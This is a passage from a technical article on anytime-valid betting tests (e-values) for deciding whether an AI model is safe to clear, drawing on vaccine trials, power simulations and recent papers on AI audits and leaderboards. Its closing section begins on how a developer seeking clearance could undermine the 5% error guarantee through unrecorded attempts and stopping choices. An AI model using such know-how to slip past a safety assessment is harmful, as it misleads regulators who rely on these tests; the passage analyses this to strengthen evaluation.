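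Suppose a bet on a model exactly at the threshold pays 100 with probability 0.5%, 10 with probability 5%, and nothing otherwise, so its expected payout is 1. A regulator who requires a payout of at least 20 clears such a model 0.5% of the time. One who announces a 1% level at 100 and a 10% level at 10 clears it 5.5% of the time. Dividing each probability by its announced level and adding the results gives 0.5%/1% + 5%/10% = 1, so Grünwald's guarantee holds, but the 5.5% rate would break a public promise of at most 5% false clearances. A regulator who has made that promise can't lower the required payout below 20 after seeing the data, but can safely raise it, since every model cleared would also have passed at 20.

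Koning and van Meer explain that a developer can switch significance levels between two assessments by multiplying the remaining allowance by the new level and dividing it by the old one. After the first 40 attempts, the allowance is 49% at the 5% level. If the regulator then asks for 1%, the allowance falls to 9.8%, which is the same as requiring an e-value of about 10 from the rerun.

### Vaccine trials combined as they ran

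In 2020, medical researchers tried continuation across studies on a large scale. Teams in several countries began similar trials in healthcare workers to test whether BCG, a century-old tuberculosis vaccine, might also protect against Covid-19. *Bacillus Calmette-Guérin vaccine to reduce COVID-19 infections and hospitalisations in healthcare workers* (ter Schure, Ly and colleagues, 2022) describes two risks. With more than 20 trials under way, many of them checking interim results, one was likely to find a benefit by chance, and the others might then stop and vaccinate their control groups. Each trial might also be too small to detect a real benefit by itself. The researchers therefore set up an ALL-IN meta-analysis (short for "Anytime Live and Leading Interim"), which combines trials while they are still running.

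The analysts bet on which group each new infection would be in. If equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are at risk and the vaccine does nothing, the next infection is equally likely to be in either group. Under the alternative, a hazard ratio of 0.8, vaccinated people catch the disease at 80% of the rate of unvaccinated people, so the next infection has a 44% chance of being in the vaccinated group. An infection among the unvaccinated multiplies the e-value by 1.11, and one among the vaccinated multiplies it by 0.89. The analysts multiplied these factors within each trial, then multiplied the e-values from the trials together.

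ter Schure and colleagues made the choices that could have biased the result before they saw any data. They fixed the hazard ratio of 0.8 and the definition of an infection, and they decided which trials to include from the protocols alone. Of the 5% error allowance, they assigned 0.5% to infections and 4.5% to hospital admissions, and divided each equally between tests for benefit and for harm. The e-value for benefit thus had to reach 400 for infections and 44 for admissions. These thresholds only told the researchers when to consider stopping. A password-protected dashboard displayed the running e-values. It opened only once three trials were ready, so that no team could subtract its own result and work out another's, and the steering committee did not see interim results until all the trials had ended.

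The six trials in the main analysis had 4,433 participants. There were 251 infections among people who received BCG and 244 among those who didn't. The e-value, which took account of the number of people at risk in each hospital, was 0.023, far below 400. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an anytime-valid 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.35. ter Schure and colleagues concluded that a worthwhile effect on infections was highly unlikely, although the interval just included their target of 0.8. They could draw no conclusion about hospital admissions because there were only 20. A later meta-analysis by conventional methods, *The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection*, covered nine trials with 10,295 healthcare workers and also found no significant protection. Its odds ratio for symptomatic disease was 1.05, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from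 0.94 to 1.17.

A seventh trial had detected most of its infections with antibody tests, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis and included it in a secondary one. As in the theory, adding it only required multiplying the combined e-value of 0.023 by the trial's e-value of 1.2, which gave 0.028.

Getting the data was much harder. The researchers had identified 20 trial protocols, but legal agreements and funders' restrictions kept several trials out, and one data-transfer agreement had been in preparation for two and a half years. Some trials joined only after they had finished. As a result, nobody used the interim e-values to decide whether to start, stop or extend a trial, which had been the purpose of the design. In hindsight, the evidence on infections had hardly changed since 2020, and investigators might have stopped recruiting much earlier. The records of ongoing trials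 also changed after the analysts used them, because hospitals registered infections late or corrected earlier entries. The researchers acknowledge that these revisions may have raised the error rate somewhat, because the guarantee assumes that results stay the same once the gambler has bet on them.

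## How much statistical power does anytime validity cost?

An e-value test lets assessors stop, extend or rerun an assessment, but it has less power than a fixed-sample test with the same maximum number of attempts. It therefore needs a higher maximum to reach the same power. When the model is safe, however, the e-value test usually takes fewer attempts on average, because many assessments end early.

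### Counting attempts in the running example

Suppose the model's true success rate is 10%. By the usual normal approximation, a fixed-sample test needs

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + *z* × √(0.1 × 0.9)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]²

attempts, where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level and *z* to the desired power (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). This gives 83 attempts for 80% power and 109 for 90%. The developer has to run all of them every time, however well the model behaves.

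The table compares this with the bet on a 10% rate, which clears the model when wealth reaches 20. The averages include assessments that reach the maximum without clearing the model.

| For a model at 10% | Fixed-sample test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Power with at most 83 attempts | 80% | 65% |
| Power with at most 109 attempts | 90% | 79% |
| Maximum needed for 80% power | 83 | 115 |
| Average attempts with that maximum | 83 | 71 |
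| Maximum needed for 90% power | 109 | about 155 |
| Average attempts with that maximum | 109 | about 77 |

The betting test needs a maximum number of attempts about 40% higher, but at 90% power it uses about 30% fewer attempts on average. Without a maximum, the average is 82 to 85 attempts. More than half of assessments then end by attempt 67, but about one in twenty continues past attempt 200.

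The reduction in attempts is larger for models that are safer than expected. With the same bet, clearing a model at 5% takes 39 attempts on average, while the fixed-sample test still takes 83. Lindon and colleagues describe choosing a fixed sample size as a dilemma for web experiments. A small sample can detect a large effect early but will probably miss a small one, while a large sample can leave users exposed to a harmful change for too long.

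Assessments of dangerous models don't get this saving, because they nearly always run to the maximum sample size. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, trials of a useless drug used an average of 199 of the 200 patients per arm under both the e-value test and the group sequential design.

A second bet, aimed at showing that the effect is too small to matter, can shorten hopeless trials. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a drug that raised the response rate from 30% to 33%, where a gain had to be at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. With up to 300 patients per arm, a bet against a worthwhile gain succeeded in 53.5% of trials, compared with 14.2% for waiting until a 95% confidence sequence fell below 10 points. Part of the difference arises because the bet had a looser error limit, 10% rather than 5%.

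### Where the power goes

A fixed-sample test can use its whole 5% error allowance on one decision, while the betting test reserves some for later attempts. A model at exactly 20% has only a 3.1% chance of being cleared by attempt 83. Most of the remaining 1.9 percentage points covers later clearances, and a little is lost to overshoot.

The betting test also loses power by deciding early. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test of one success rate against another after 83 attempts depends only on the likelihood ratio for the full record. The betting test also clears some models that looked good at attempt 26 but poor by attempt 83. Those clearances use up part of the allowed error rate that a single test at the end would have used to clear models with stronger full records.

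Koning and van Meer explain the same loss mathematically. They show that, for independent observations from one distribution, the likelihood-ratio test arises from planning an optimal fixed-sample test with an enormous sample and a tiny significance level. The likelihood-ratio test therefore suits a very distant deadline, and it predictably does worse than a test designed for attempt 83.

### How large is the loss in simulations?

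Koning and van Meer compare tests on 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is a mean of 0. The ordinary one-sided *z*-test rejects it 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood-ratio test that uses 0.3 as the alternative rejects it at some point within the 100 observations 79% of the time. If the sequential test instead has to estimate the mean as it goes, using the value that best fits the data so far, it rejects the null hypothesis 47% of the time.

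In this example, testing continuously with the right bet loses 12 points of power, and not knowing which bet to make loses another 32. The *z*-test does not need to know the true mean, because the same cutoff is best against every positive mean. The 32-point loss also depends on how the bet is learned. Relying on the best-fitting value after only a few observations leads to wild early bets, and the more cautious methods described earlier lose less.

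Sokolova and Sokolov ran the same 20-look trials, with a 2.5% error limit, for a drug that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. The results were:

| Method | False positive rate | Power | Average patients per arm when the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential (O'Brien–Fleming type) | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Calibrated Bayesian | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

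A single test of all 200 patients per arm would have had about 88% power by the normal approximation, so the 20 planned looks reduced power by about 2 percentage points and the e-value test reduced it by about 16. Earlier stopping didn't make up for the e-value test's lower power, since its average sample was almost the same as the group sequential design's. Its false positive rate was also less than half of the allowed rate. The Bayesian rule stopped when the posterior probability that the drug was better passed about 99.8%, a threshold the researchers chose by simulation to limit false positives. Applying the same strict threshold at every look makes early stopping relatively easy but reduces power at the end, much as in Pocock's design.

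In 14.1% of trials of the effective drug, the group sequential design detected the benefit and the e-value test did not. The reverse happened in 0.2%.

With five looks instead of 20, the gap widened to 87.0% power for the group sequential design against 68.6% for the e-value test. Sokolova and Sokolov report that the order reversed when they analyzed the data after every pair of patients, with 75.0% power for the e-value test and only 10.0% for the group sequential design. That reversal is probably a calibration error, because their recalibrated group sequential rule combined this low power with a false positive rate of 4.3%, well above its 2.5% target.

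Theory also gives no reason to expect the collapse. An O'Brien–Fleming design compares a running total with a constant boundary, which was 2.145 with 20 looks. With continuous looks, the total behaves roughly like Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and its chance of ever crossing the boundary is twice its chance of ending above it. Keeping the error at 2.5% requires raising the boundary to about 2.24. By the same approximation, power would still be about 86%. The O'Brien–Fleming design therefore probably keeps its advantage under continuous monitoring, as long as the maximum sample size is fixed in advance.

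The loss of power depends heavily on the effect. With five looks and a response rate that rose from 30% to 40%, the e-value test had 26.2% power and the group sequential design had 54.7%. When the rate rose from 10% to 30%, power was 97.8% and 99.9%, but that gap had to be small because both tests almost always detected the effect.

Small effects are hard to detect with either kind of test. Sokolova and Sokolov modelled one simulation on the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19, with death rates of 25.7% under usual care and 22.9% with the drug. With 2,000 patients per arm, the e-value test had 31.4% power, while an ordinary test with the same number of patients would have had about 54%. The e-value test would have needed about 3,460 patients per arm on average. The e-value figures assume a well-chosen bet. In the main simulation, a stake about a third of the best size cut the power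 from 72% to 12%.

### Tracking the final test

Koning and van Meer argue that anytime-valid tests can avoid losing power if the maximum sample size is set. Their method starts with an ordinary fixed-sample test and calculates, at each point during data collection, the probability that this test will reject the null hypothesis at the full sample size, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true.

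For example, suppose the developer plans 100 attempts and the final test clears the model if it succeeds 13 times or fewer. After *n* attempts with *S* successes, the probability is

*Q*(*n*) = P(at most 13 − *S* successes in the remaining 100 − *n* attempts, if the success rate is 20%).

*Q* starts at 4.7%, the error rate of the final test, and ends at 1 if the test clears the model or 0 if it doesn't. Before each attempt, the current value is the average of the two possible next values:

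*Q*(*n*) = 0.2 × (*Q* after a success) + 0.8 × (*Q* after a failure).

*Q* is therefore a fair game when the success rate is exactly 20%. At higher rates, successes are more common and lower *Q*, so the game is unfavourable to the developer. Dividing *Q* by its starting value gives a test supermartingale that starts at 1, which Koning and van Meer call an induced sequential test.

An earlier section described a fixed-sample test as a ticket that costs 1 and pays either about 20 or nothing. While the assessment is still running, the ticket's fair resale price is *Q* divided by 4.7%. After 5 successes in 50 attempts, *Q* is 31%, so the ticket is worth 6.6. The gambler who bets half their wealth each time holds 6.3 on the same record.

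For normally distributed data with known standard deviation σ and *N* planned observations, the one-sided *z*-test of a mean of zero gives

*Q*(*n*) = Φ[(*T*/σ − 1.645 × √*N*) / √(*N* − *n*)],

where *T* is the sum of the observations so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the distance between the current total and the total required at the end. The denominator is the typical size of the random movement still to come, so a given lead counts for more as the end approaches. At observation *N* the induced test agrees exactly with the *z*-test, so in Koning and van Meer's example its power is 91%.

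Koning and van Meer prove that, for a null hypothesis with a single distribution, every anytime-valid test that can't be improved upon is induced by some final test. Anytime-valid tests of this kind therefore differ in which final test induces them, and one induced by a final test at observation 100 will be strongest at that observation.

However, the induced test allows little early stopping, because *Q* reaches 1 only when the final test is certain to reject. In the running example that requires 87 failures, so the developer can save at most 13 attempts. With normal data, *Q* never reaches 1 before the last observation, which could in theory be extreme enough to change the result. In Koning and van Meer's illustration, *Q* stays above 99.9% after observation 77 of 100 but doesn't reach 1 until the end. Their method therefore preserves power at the maximum sample size but leaves the average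 sample size almost unchanged.

### Stopping when the result is nearly certain

Stochastic curtailment, an older method that Lan and colleagues proposed in 1982, stops as soon as *Q* passes a threshold γ slightly below 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that *Q* ever reaches γ under the null hypothesis is at most *Q*(0)/γ.

The test on 100 attempts has a little room for this because its error rate is 4.7%, not the full 5%. Setting γ to 4.7%/5%, or about 94%, keeps the overall error within 5%. The ticket is worth 20 when *Q* reaches this threshold. After 6 successes in 80 attempts, *Q* is 97%, so the regulator can clear the model 20 attempts early. The test still clears every model that would pass at attempt 100, so its power for a model at 10% remains at least 88%.

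But curtailment is slow to clear a very safe model. If every attempt fails, *Q* crosses the threshold at about attempt 55, while the betting test clears the model at attempt 26. Curtailment depends on whether a dangerous model with the same record would still pass at the end, and a long run of failures does not settle that while many attempts remain.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, develop curtailment into a general procedure. They lower the level of the final test from 5% to 4.75% and stop when *Q* reaches 95%. In a typical design with 90% power, the stricter level reduces power by about half a percentage point, and increasing the maximum sample size by about 2% restores it.

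Their main simulation uses normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.13. Power was 0.90 for a fixed-sample test with 500 observations, 0.91 for the predictive test with a maximum of 510, and 0.44 for an e-process with the same maximum. In a similar design, the predictive test stopped after 400 observations on average, with a maximum of 509.

The threshold γ controls a trade-off between early stopping and power. With a maximum sample size of 500, lowering γ from 95% to 10% (and making the final test much stricter to compensate) cut the average sample size from 384 to 244 but also reduced power to 0.82.

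E-values generally lose less power than the figure of 0.44 suggests. The e-process that Holmes and Walker describe spreads its bets over possible means with a standard deviation of 1, so most of the money is on effects far larger than 0.13. It also bets in both directions, whereas the power of 0.90 with 500 observations is for a one-sided test. A likelihood-ratio test that bet on the correct mean would have had about 79% power here, the same as in Koning and van Meer's example. Holmes and Walker also say that existing methods often need nearly twice the maximum sample to match a fixed test. When the bet is near the true mean, the increase is closer to the 40% in the running example.

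The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how large a maximum sample is feasible. Holmes and Walker's test reduces the average sample size by about 20% but raises the maximum by 2%. A betting test with well-chosen bets reduces the average by about 30% but raises the maximum by 40%. Its average reduction is larger if the model turns out to be much safer than expected.

Holmes and Walker also reanalysed the International Stroke Trial, comparing survival in 9,071 patients assigned to aspirin and 10,326 who were not. The ordinary analysis of the complete data found a significant difference. The predictive test reached its threshold 7 months into a 15-month timeline, but this shows only how quickly the test can confirm a result already known to be positive.

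### What happens after the last planned attempt?

Holmes and Walker's procedure gives the same guarantee as an e-process up to the planned maximum. The developer must choose the maximum and the final test before seeing any results, but does not need to plan the interim looks.

The guarantees differ once the maximum has passed, because *Q* ends at exactly 0 or 1. If the model falls one success short, *Q* is 0 and, as after any failed yes-or-no test, the developer has nothing to carry into a later test. Starting a new assessment with another 5% allowance would bring back the problem of repeated testing. With an ordinary e-process, the developer would still have some wealth after a near miss and could continue testing.

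A developer who expects to need more attempts can leave the plan before it ends and use the unfinished test's allowance for a new test. Suppose the model has succeeded 12 times in the first 90 of 100 planned attempts. It will pass only if it succeeds at most once in the last 10, and *Q* is 38%, so the ticket is worth 8.0. The developer can exchange it for a wealth of 8.0 and continue with the ordinary bet, with no deadline, until wealth reaches 20.

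Two of Holmes and Walker's refinements weaken even this option. Ville's inequality is slightly loose, so they also use simulation to find the lowest threshold that keeps the error at 5%. For the normal test, this lowers γ from 95% to 88%, and the ticket is then worth only 18.5. That threshold is valid only for the planned test and its planned maximum, so it does not carry over if the developer switches to another bet.

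The other refinement extends the method to tests with unknown quantities, such as a *t*-test with unknown variance. The procedure estimates the missing quantity from the data so far and predicts the final result as if the estimate were correct. *Q* is then no longer a fair game, so dividing it by its starting value doesn't give an e-value that a regulator could multiply by evidence from another assessment. Researchers can still use simulation to control the error rate. In Holmes and Walker's example, with looks from observation 100 to 500, the simulated error rate was 4.7%. Holmes and Walker present not needing a fair game as an advantage because it allows many more kinds of test, and it is an advantage for a study with a firm end.

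### Betting with a deadline

A gambler can also take the deadline into account directly. In *Adaptive Clinical Trials Based on Design-Optimal E-Values with Automatic Curtailment*, Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026) use dynamic programming to compute the best stake for every combination of current wealth and remaining observations. For each possible level of wealth before the last observation, they find the stake with the best chance of reaching 20. They then use those results to find the best stakes one observation earlier, and repeat this step back to the first observation.

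In the running example, suppose one attempt remains and the gambler has 17. The usual half stake would bring at most 19.1, short of the 20 needed. Staking 71% reaches 20 if the attempt fails, which happens 90% of the time if the model's success rate is 10%. The best strategy is generally to bet more than usual when behind schedule and less when ahead. Some positions are hopeless, because a winning bet can multiply wealth by at most 1.25. With ten attempts left, a gambler with less than about 2.1 can't reach 20 and may as well stop.

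Baas and colleagues tested their method on a design from early cancer trials, with at most 50 patients and a null hypothesis that at most 10% respond to the drug. They set the true response rate at 24.2% to give the ordinary binomial test about 80% power. The strategy that maximises power at patient 50 matched or exceeded the ordinary test's power and used fewer patients on average when the drug worked. The standard growth-maximising bet had lower power than both a strategy designed to minimise the average sample size and conventional stochastic curtailment.

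A betting test can have more power than an ordinary test at the ordinary test's own sample size because responses come in whole numbers. With 50 patients, the binomial test must require 10 responses, since requiring 9 would raise the error rate to 5.8%. Its error rate is then only 2.5%, half of the permitted 5%. A betting test can use some of the remainder by treating records with the same number of responses differently according to their order. With continuous data this advantage would disappear, and the ordinary test would again set the upper limit on power.

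The betting strategy also depends on what the designers want. The version that maximises power bets cautiously until the deadline approaches, so it rarely succeeds early. Baas and colleagues recommend a compromise that minimises the average sample size while keeping power at 80% or more, and that stops when continuing is no longer worthwhile. In a fully sequential trial, its power and average sample size were similar to those of stochastic curtailment.

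These are still valid e-values, so the guarantee holds even if the plan changes. If the trial's maximum changes, the investigators can recalculate the best stakes from the current wealth. They can also analyse patients in batches of any size without losing power, as long as they process the results in order and the maximum stays the same. After the deadline, they can continue betting with any remaining wealth.

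The gambler will often have nothing left, because a gambler who is behind near the end may stake everything. Banning all-in bets leaves a small amount, but Baas and colleagues note that starting a new experiment from 1 can be more efficient than continuing with a tiny e-value. For a developer seeking clearance, such a restart would also create a new 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model. Baas and colleagues add that a small e-value from these strategies is not evidence for the null hypothesis. It may only mean that the gambler took a large risk close to the deadline.

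Most of the optimal strategies also avoid overshoot, which is wasted in ordinary betting. On the earlier record with successes at attempts 12 and 25, the gambler had 19.5 at attempt 39 and staked half of it, for a possible total of 22. A stake of about 10% would have been enough to reach 20, and a success would then have left 17.6 instead of 9.8. Baas and colleagues cite a more general method by Fischer and Ramdas that removes overshoot from test supermartingales, which leads to earlier rejection. In the running example, overshoot adds at most about three attempts to an average of 82, so correcting it recovers little of the lost power. Planning for a deadline recovers much more, but it does so by using up evidence that an ordinary e-process would keep for later.

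## What has been found when AI systems were evaluated this way?

Researchers have begun to try anytime-valid methods on AI systems. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg et al., 2023), an early example, applied testing by betting to fairness audits. Six papers from 2026 cover searches for weak spots, accuracy estimates, leaderboards and the consistency of a model's output. All six measure ordinary performance, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. None tests for dangerous capabilities or reports that an AI safety institute or a developer has used the methods to decide whether a model is safe.

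The testers were researchers or their software, and none of them needed a model to pass. Their results show how well the error guarantee holds when testers check the results often and choose tests as they go, but they provide little evidence about testing by a developer who wants its model to pass.

### Searching for weak spots

An AI system can have a good average score and still do poorly on some kinds of input. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study audits in which the auditor decides after each result what to test next and whether to stop. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold *q*. The problem here is low scores, rather than high success rates as in the running example.

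The paper sets two null hypotheses against each other:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has a weakness.
- The auditor's null is that, by observation *m* at the latest, the auditor will have found a failing subgroup and will pick only failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws an input from it at random and bets that the system will get it wrong. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 65%. A wrong answer multiplies wealth by 0.35/0.15 = 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85 = 0.76. If the model's null is true, every subgroup the auditor is allowed to choose has an average accuracy of at least 85%, so each bet is fair or unfavourable however the auditor chose it. On a subgroup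 with 60% accuracy, wealth would reach 20 after about 17 to 22 questions on average.

An auditor usually takes time to find a weak subgroup and loses money on bets in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try setting the bets with a failure rate estimated from earlier answers, and a version that divides the starting money among gamblers who begin at different observations. Gamblers who start late still have their share when the auditor finds the weakness.

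The auditor's null is harder to test because it concerns what the auditor will do later. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation *m* no anytime-valid test of it at the 5% level can have more than 5% power. If the auditor never settles on failing subgroups, the null is false. Changing only the choices from observation *m* onwards, so that every subgroup picked from then on is a failing one, makes the null true but leaves the probabilities of the earlier observations unchanged. A test that stops before *m* therefore rejects equally often in both cases, and the error limit caps that rate at 5%.

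The test for passing the audit therefore starts betting at observation *m*, this time on right answers. With a threshold of 85%, a right answer can multiply wealth by at most 1/0.85 = 1.18, so even a perfect system needs 19 more observations to pass. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

### Simulated science questions and real clinical notes

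Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. The questions were real, but they simulated whether an AI system answered each one correctly. In three versions, the system did badly at chemistry, where its accuracy was 25–40% in the worst version and 60–77% in the mildest. The system had no failure mode in a fourth version. The threshold was 85%, *m* was 40 and each audit could use up to 250 observations.

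The main auditor was a program with no prior information about the weakness in chemistry. After every answer, it retrained a small group of neural networks to predict where the system would fail, then used their predictions to choose its next question. Across 100 repetitions of each setting, it found the failure modes far more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. The most powerful test combined learned bets with staggered starts. An auditor with prior information about the weakness could detect it in 15 to 25 observations.

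When the system had no failure mode, no method reported one in 100 audits. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, within the 5% guarantee. It is a mild check, however, because the simulated system scored 92–96% in chemistry and at least 85% elsewhere. The results changed little when the researchers set *m* to 10 or 70.

The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. In 11 of the 28 categories, agreement fell below a threshold of 83%.

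Zhou and colleagues ran 40 simulated audits on these stored comparisons. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). The same combination of learned bets and staggered starts again had the most power, and only an auditor given the weak categories in advance needed fewer observations. Because the weaknesses were real, the experiment could measure power but not false alarms. Two of the researchers had helped build the system, but they were trying to expose its weaknesses.

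### Why passing a weak audit certifies little

In the GPQA simulation, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real failure mode, without making a statistical error. Suppose a system scores 60% on a tenth of its inputs and 96% on the rest, for an average of 92.4%. An auditor who samples from all inputs at random will see about 92% correct answers and, with a well-chosen bet, will pass the system about 120 observations after *m* on average. This auditor's null is false because the auditor never samples the weak tenth separately.

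A pass therefore describes the auditor's search as well as the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit, provided that the auditor's strategy eventually settles on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Both conditions must hold for a pass to certify that the system has no failure mode. Real audits are finite, and the 5% error rate doesn't measure how good the auditor is. In the simulation, passing also took longer when the auditor was better at finding subgroups where the system performed poorly.

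When auditors write their own test questions, as they often must for new systems, the result applies only to the mix of questions they tend to write. A failure mode they detect may occur on fewer than 5% of real users' questions, and a system that passes may still fail on questions the auditor would never think of.

### Estimating one model's accuracy

Hsu and Shekhar study a simpler problem, estimating a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Their method, described earlier, uses older models' records to choose the questions. They compare two ways of building the confidence sequence, one from likelihood ratios and one from bets on the mean.

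The first test was idealised, in that the tester already knew the model's chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. The likelihood-ratio version usually needed fewer questions than the betting version to reach a given interval width. The betting version did much better with questions picked at random than with those expected to make the evidence grow fastest.

Hsu and Shekhar then replaced this perfect knowledge with predictions and tried five kinds of synthetic model. Betting with random questions was competitive throughout, and the intervals generally shrank more slowly when the new model was unlike the older ones. This may limit the savings on a new frontier model, for which past records could be a poor guide. They report that the intervals kept their coverage but claim no general saving over random sampling.

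### Leaderboards that people check while testing continues

A leaderboard ranks models by their average scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test items. Operators often check the standings as results arrive and stop testing once the order seems clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measure how much less reliable this makes ordinary methods and propose an alternative that gives each model a range of possible ranks.

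The method starts with every possible ranking, including ties. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first is more accurate than the second. If a given ranking is correct, some of these gamblers are making bets that are fair or unfavourable to them. When those gamblers' average wealth reaches 20, the method discards the ranking. It averages their wealth rather than multiplying it because all the models answer the same questions. At any time, the operator can report what the remaining rankings agree on.

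Khosravi and Huo simulated six models on 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one look produced a false statement. The target for every method is at most 5%. The two ordinary methods use different tests to compare pairs of models.

| True abilities | Ordinary, exact McNemar test | Ordinary, *z*-test | Anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
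| All six models equal | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Some models tied in pairs | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No ties, gaps of 0.4 percentage points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The ordinary methods were wrong in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs with a single planned look at six equal models, so repeated looking caused the excess errors.

The researchers also replayed stored results for 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using random orders of the questions. They could establish whether each model belonged in the top three on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most models were far from third place and could drop out early. When only the 20 best models were included, 31% was needed. These savings are hypothetical because the models had already answered every question, but an operator using the method could have stopped at those points. One of 900 replays with smaller groups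 of models produced a false statement.

Putting the leading models in full order was harder. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established 50% of the true differences among the top 20 models, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had established none. At a single planned look halfway through, it matched or beat the strongest ordinary method on five of six benchmarks, though ordinary methods did better at earlier planned looks. The guarantee requires a fixed set of models and a random order of questions that nobody changes in response to the results.

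*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different source of uncertainty. Models can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning a benchmark may change the ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models in a different order from the 20 runs combined. All the reversals involved three closely matched models.

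Gao and colleagues' method tests whether one model's expected score on the whole benchmark is higher than another's. Two models may be equal on average even though each is better at some questions. A gambler who bets more on certain questions could then make money even though the averages are equal. The method therefore makes each stake proportional to the weight of the questions in the final average. Users can check the results after every complete run of the benchmark, but not partway through one.

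In simulations with ten models and 100 questions, the new method stayed within its 5% error limit in every setting. Three uncorrected or fixed-sample methods clearly exceeded it. An earlier anytime-valid method also clearly exceeded it when the differences between models varied from question to question or when answers within a dialogue were related, because both conditions violate its assumption that observations are independent and similar.

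On GSM8K, the new method settled 41 of 45 comparisons between ten real models after two runs, while the next-best valid method needed six runs, or 79,140 queries. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, the new method identified the top four models after four runs, compared with 17.

These savings depend on groups of questions within each run being independent of one another. A more cautious version, which treats each complete run as one observation, could not identify the top four on ACEBench within 20 runs. Gao and colleagues warn that changing the random seed does not make runs independent if they share a cache or a source of randomness in the grading.

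Neither leaderboard paper covers companies that tune a model to the benchmark or choose which versions to submit.

### Consistent answers and reliable agents

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to decide when to stop asking a model the same question. The user must choose an answer before seeing the samples, and the test then certifies that it is the one the model gives most often, even if the full list of possible answers is unknown. Ota and colleagues report that the test's errors stayed within the limit in simulations and experiments with language models. But the test measures consistency, not accuracy or danger, because it would certify a wrong answer if the model usually gave that answer.

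Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, certify the reliability of systems of several AI agents working together. Their null hypothesis is that the system has at most an 80% chance of completing each mission, given everything seen so far. This is the running example with success and failure swapped, so a completed mission takes the place of a failed hazardous attempt. One of their bets has the same multipliers, 1.125 after a completed mission and 0.5 after a failed one.

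To check the error rate, they simulated 8,000 streams of 500 missions, each with a true success rate of exactly 80%, so any certificate was false. They repeated this for six bets, and for each bet at most 4.71% of streams ever reached a wealth of 20, within the 5% limit. The table shows five of the bets.

| Multiplier after a completed mission | Multiplier after a failed mission | Streams with a false certificate | Average mission at which it appeared |
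|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 | 0.75 | 3.87% | 246 |
| 1.125 | 0.5 | 4.71% | 84 |
| 1.175 | 0.3 | 4.47% | 40 |
| 1.225 | 0.1 | 4.41% | 19 |
| 1.2475 | 0.01 | 4.42% | 15 |

The times in the last column come from the streams at exactly 80%, so they describe how quickly false certificates appear. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead interpret them as the time it takes to certify a reliable system, and conclude that a bad bet can make certification 28 times slower. (The slowest bet, omitted from the table, took 404 missions on average.) The bet in the bottom row looks fastest because it rarely leads to a certificate unless the first 14 missions all succeed. If a system completes 90% of its missions, this bet would certify it less than 30% of the time. The bet in the second row is the best for such a system, and would certify it after 82 to 85 missions on average.

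The simulation confirms that the software stays within its error limit in a simple case. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested real agents, but they fixed the size of their main experiment, 18,000 missions, in advance.

The condition "given everything seen so far" is essential. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a null hypothesis of 50% and a system whose missions all succeed or all fail, depending on a single coin toss. Each mission alone has a 50% chance of success, but after one success the rest are certain to succeed. If a gambler bets half their wealth on success each time, their wealth then passes 20 at the eighth mission, so the system is falsely certified half the time. An AI assessment could fail in the same way if one hidden factor, such as a faulty test environment, affected every attempt.

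## What can a developer do that the guarantee does not cover?

Unlike the testers in those experiments, a developer who wants clearance has something to gain from a pass. The 5% limit holds only if every attempt is recorded, the tester places each bet before the attempt it concerns, and the decision to stop depends only on the record. The developer largely controls these conditions. The limit also applies to one model at a time, and to the measured success rate, which may be lower than the rate the model could achieve.

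### Hidden runs

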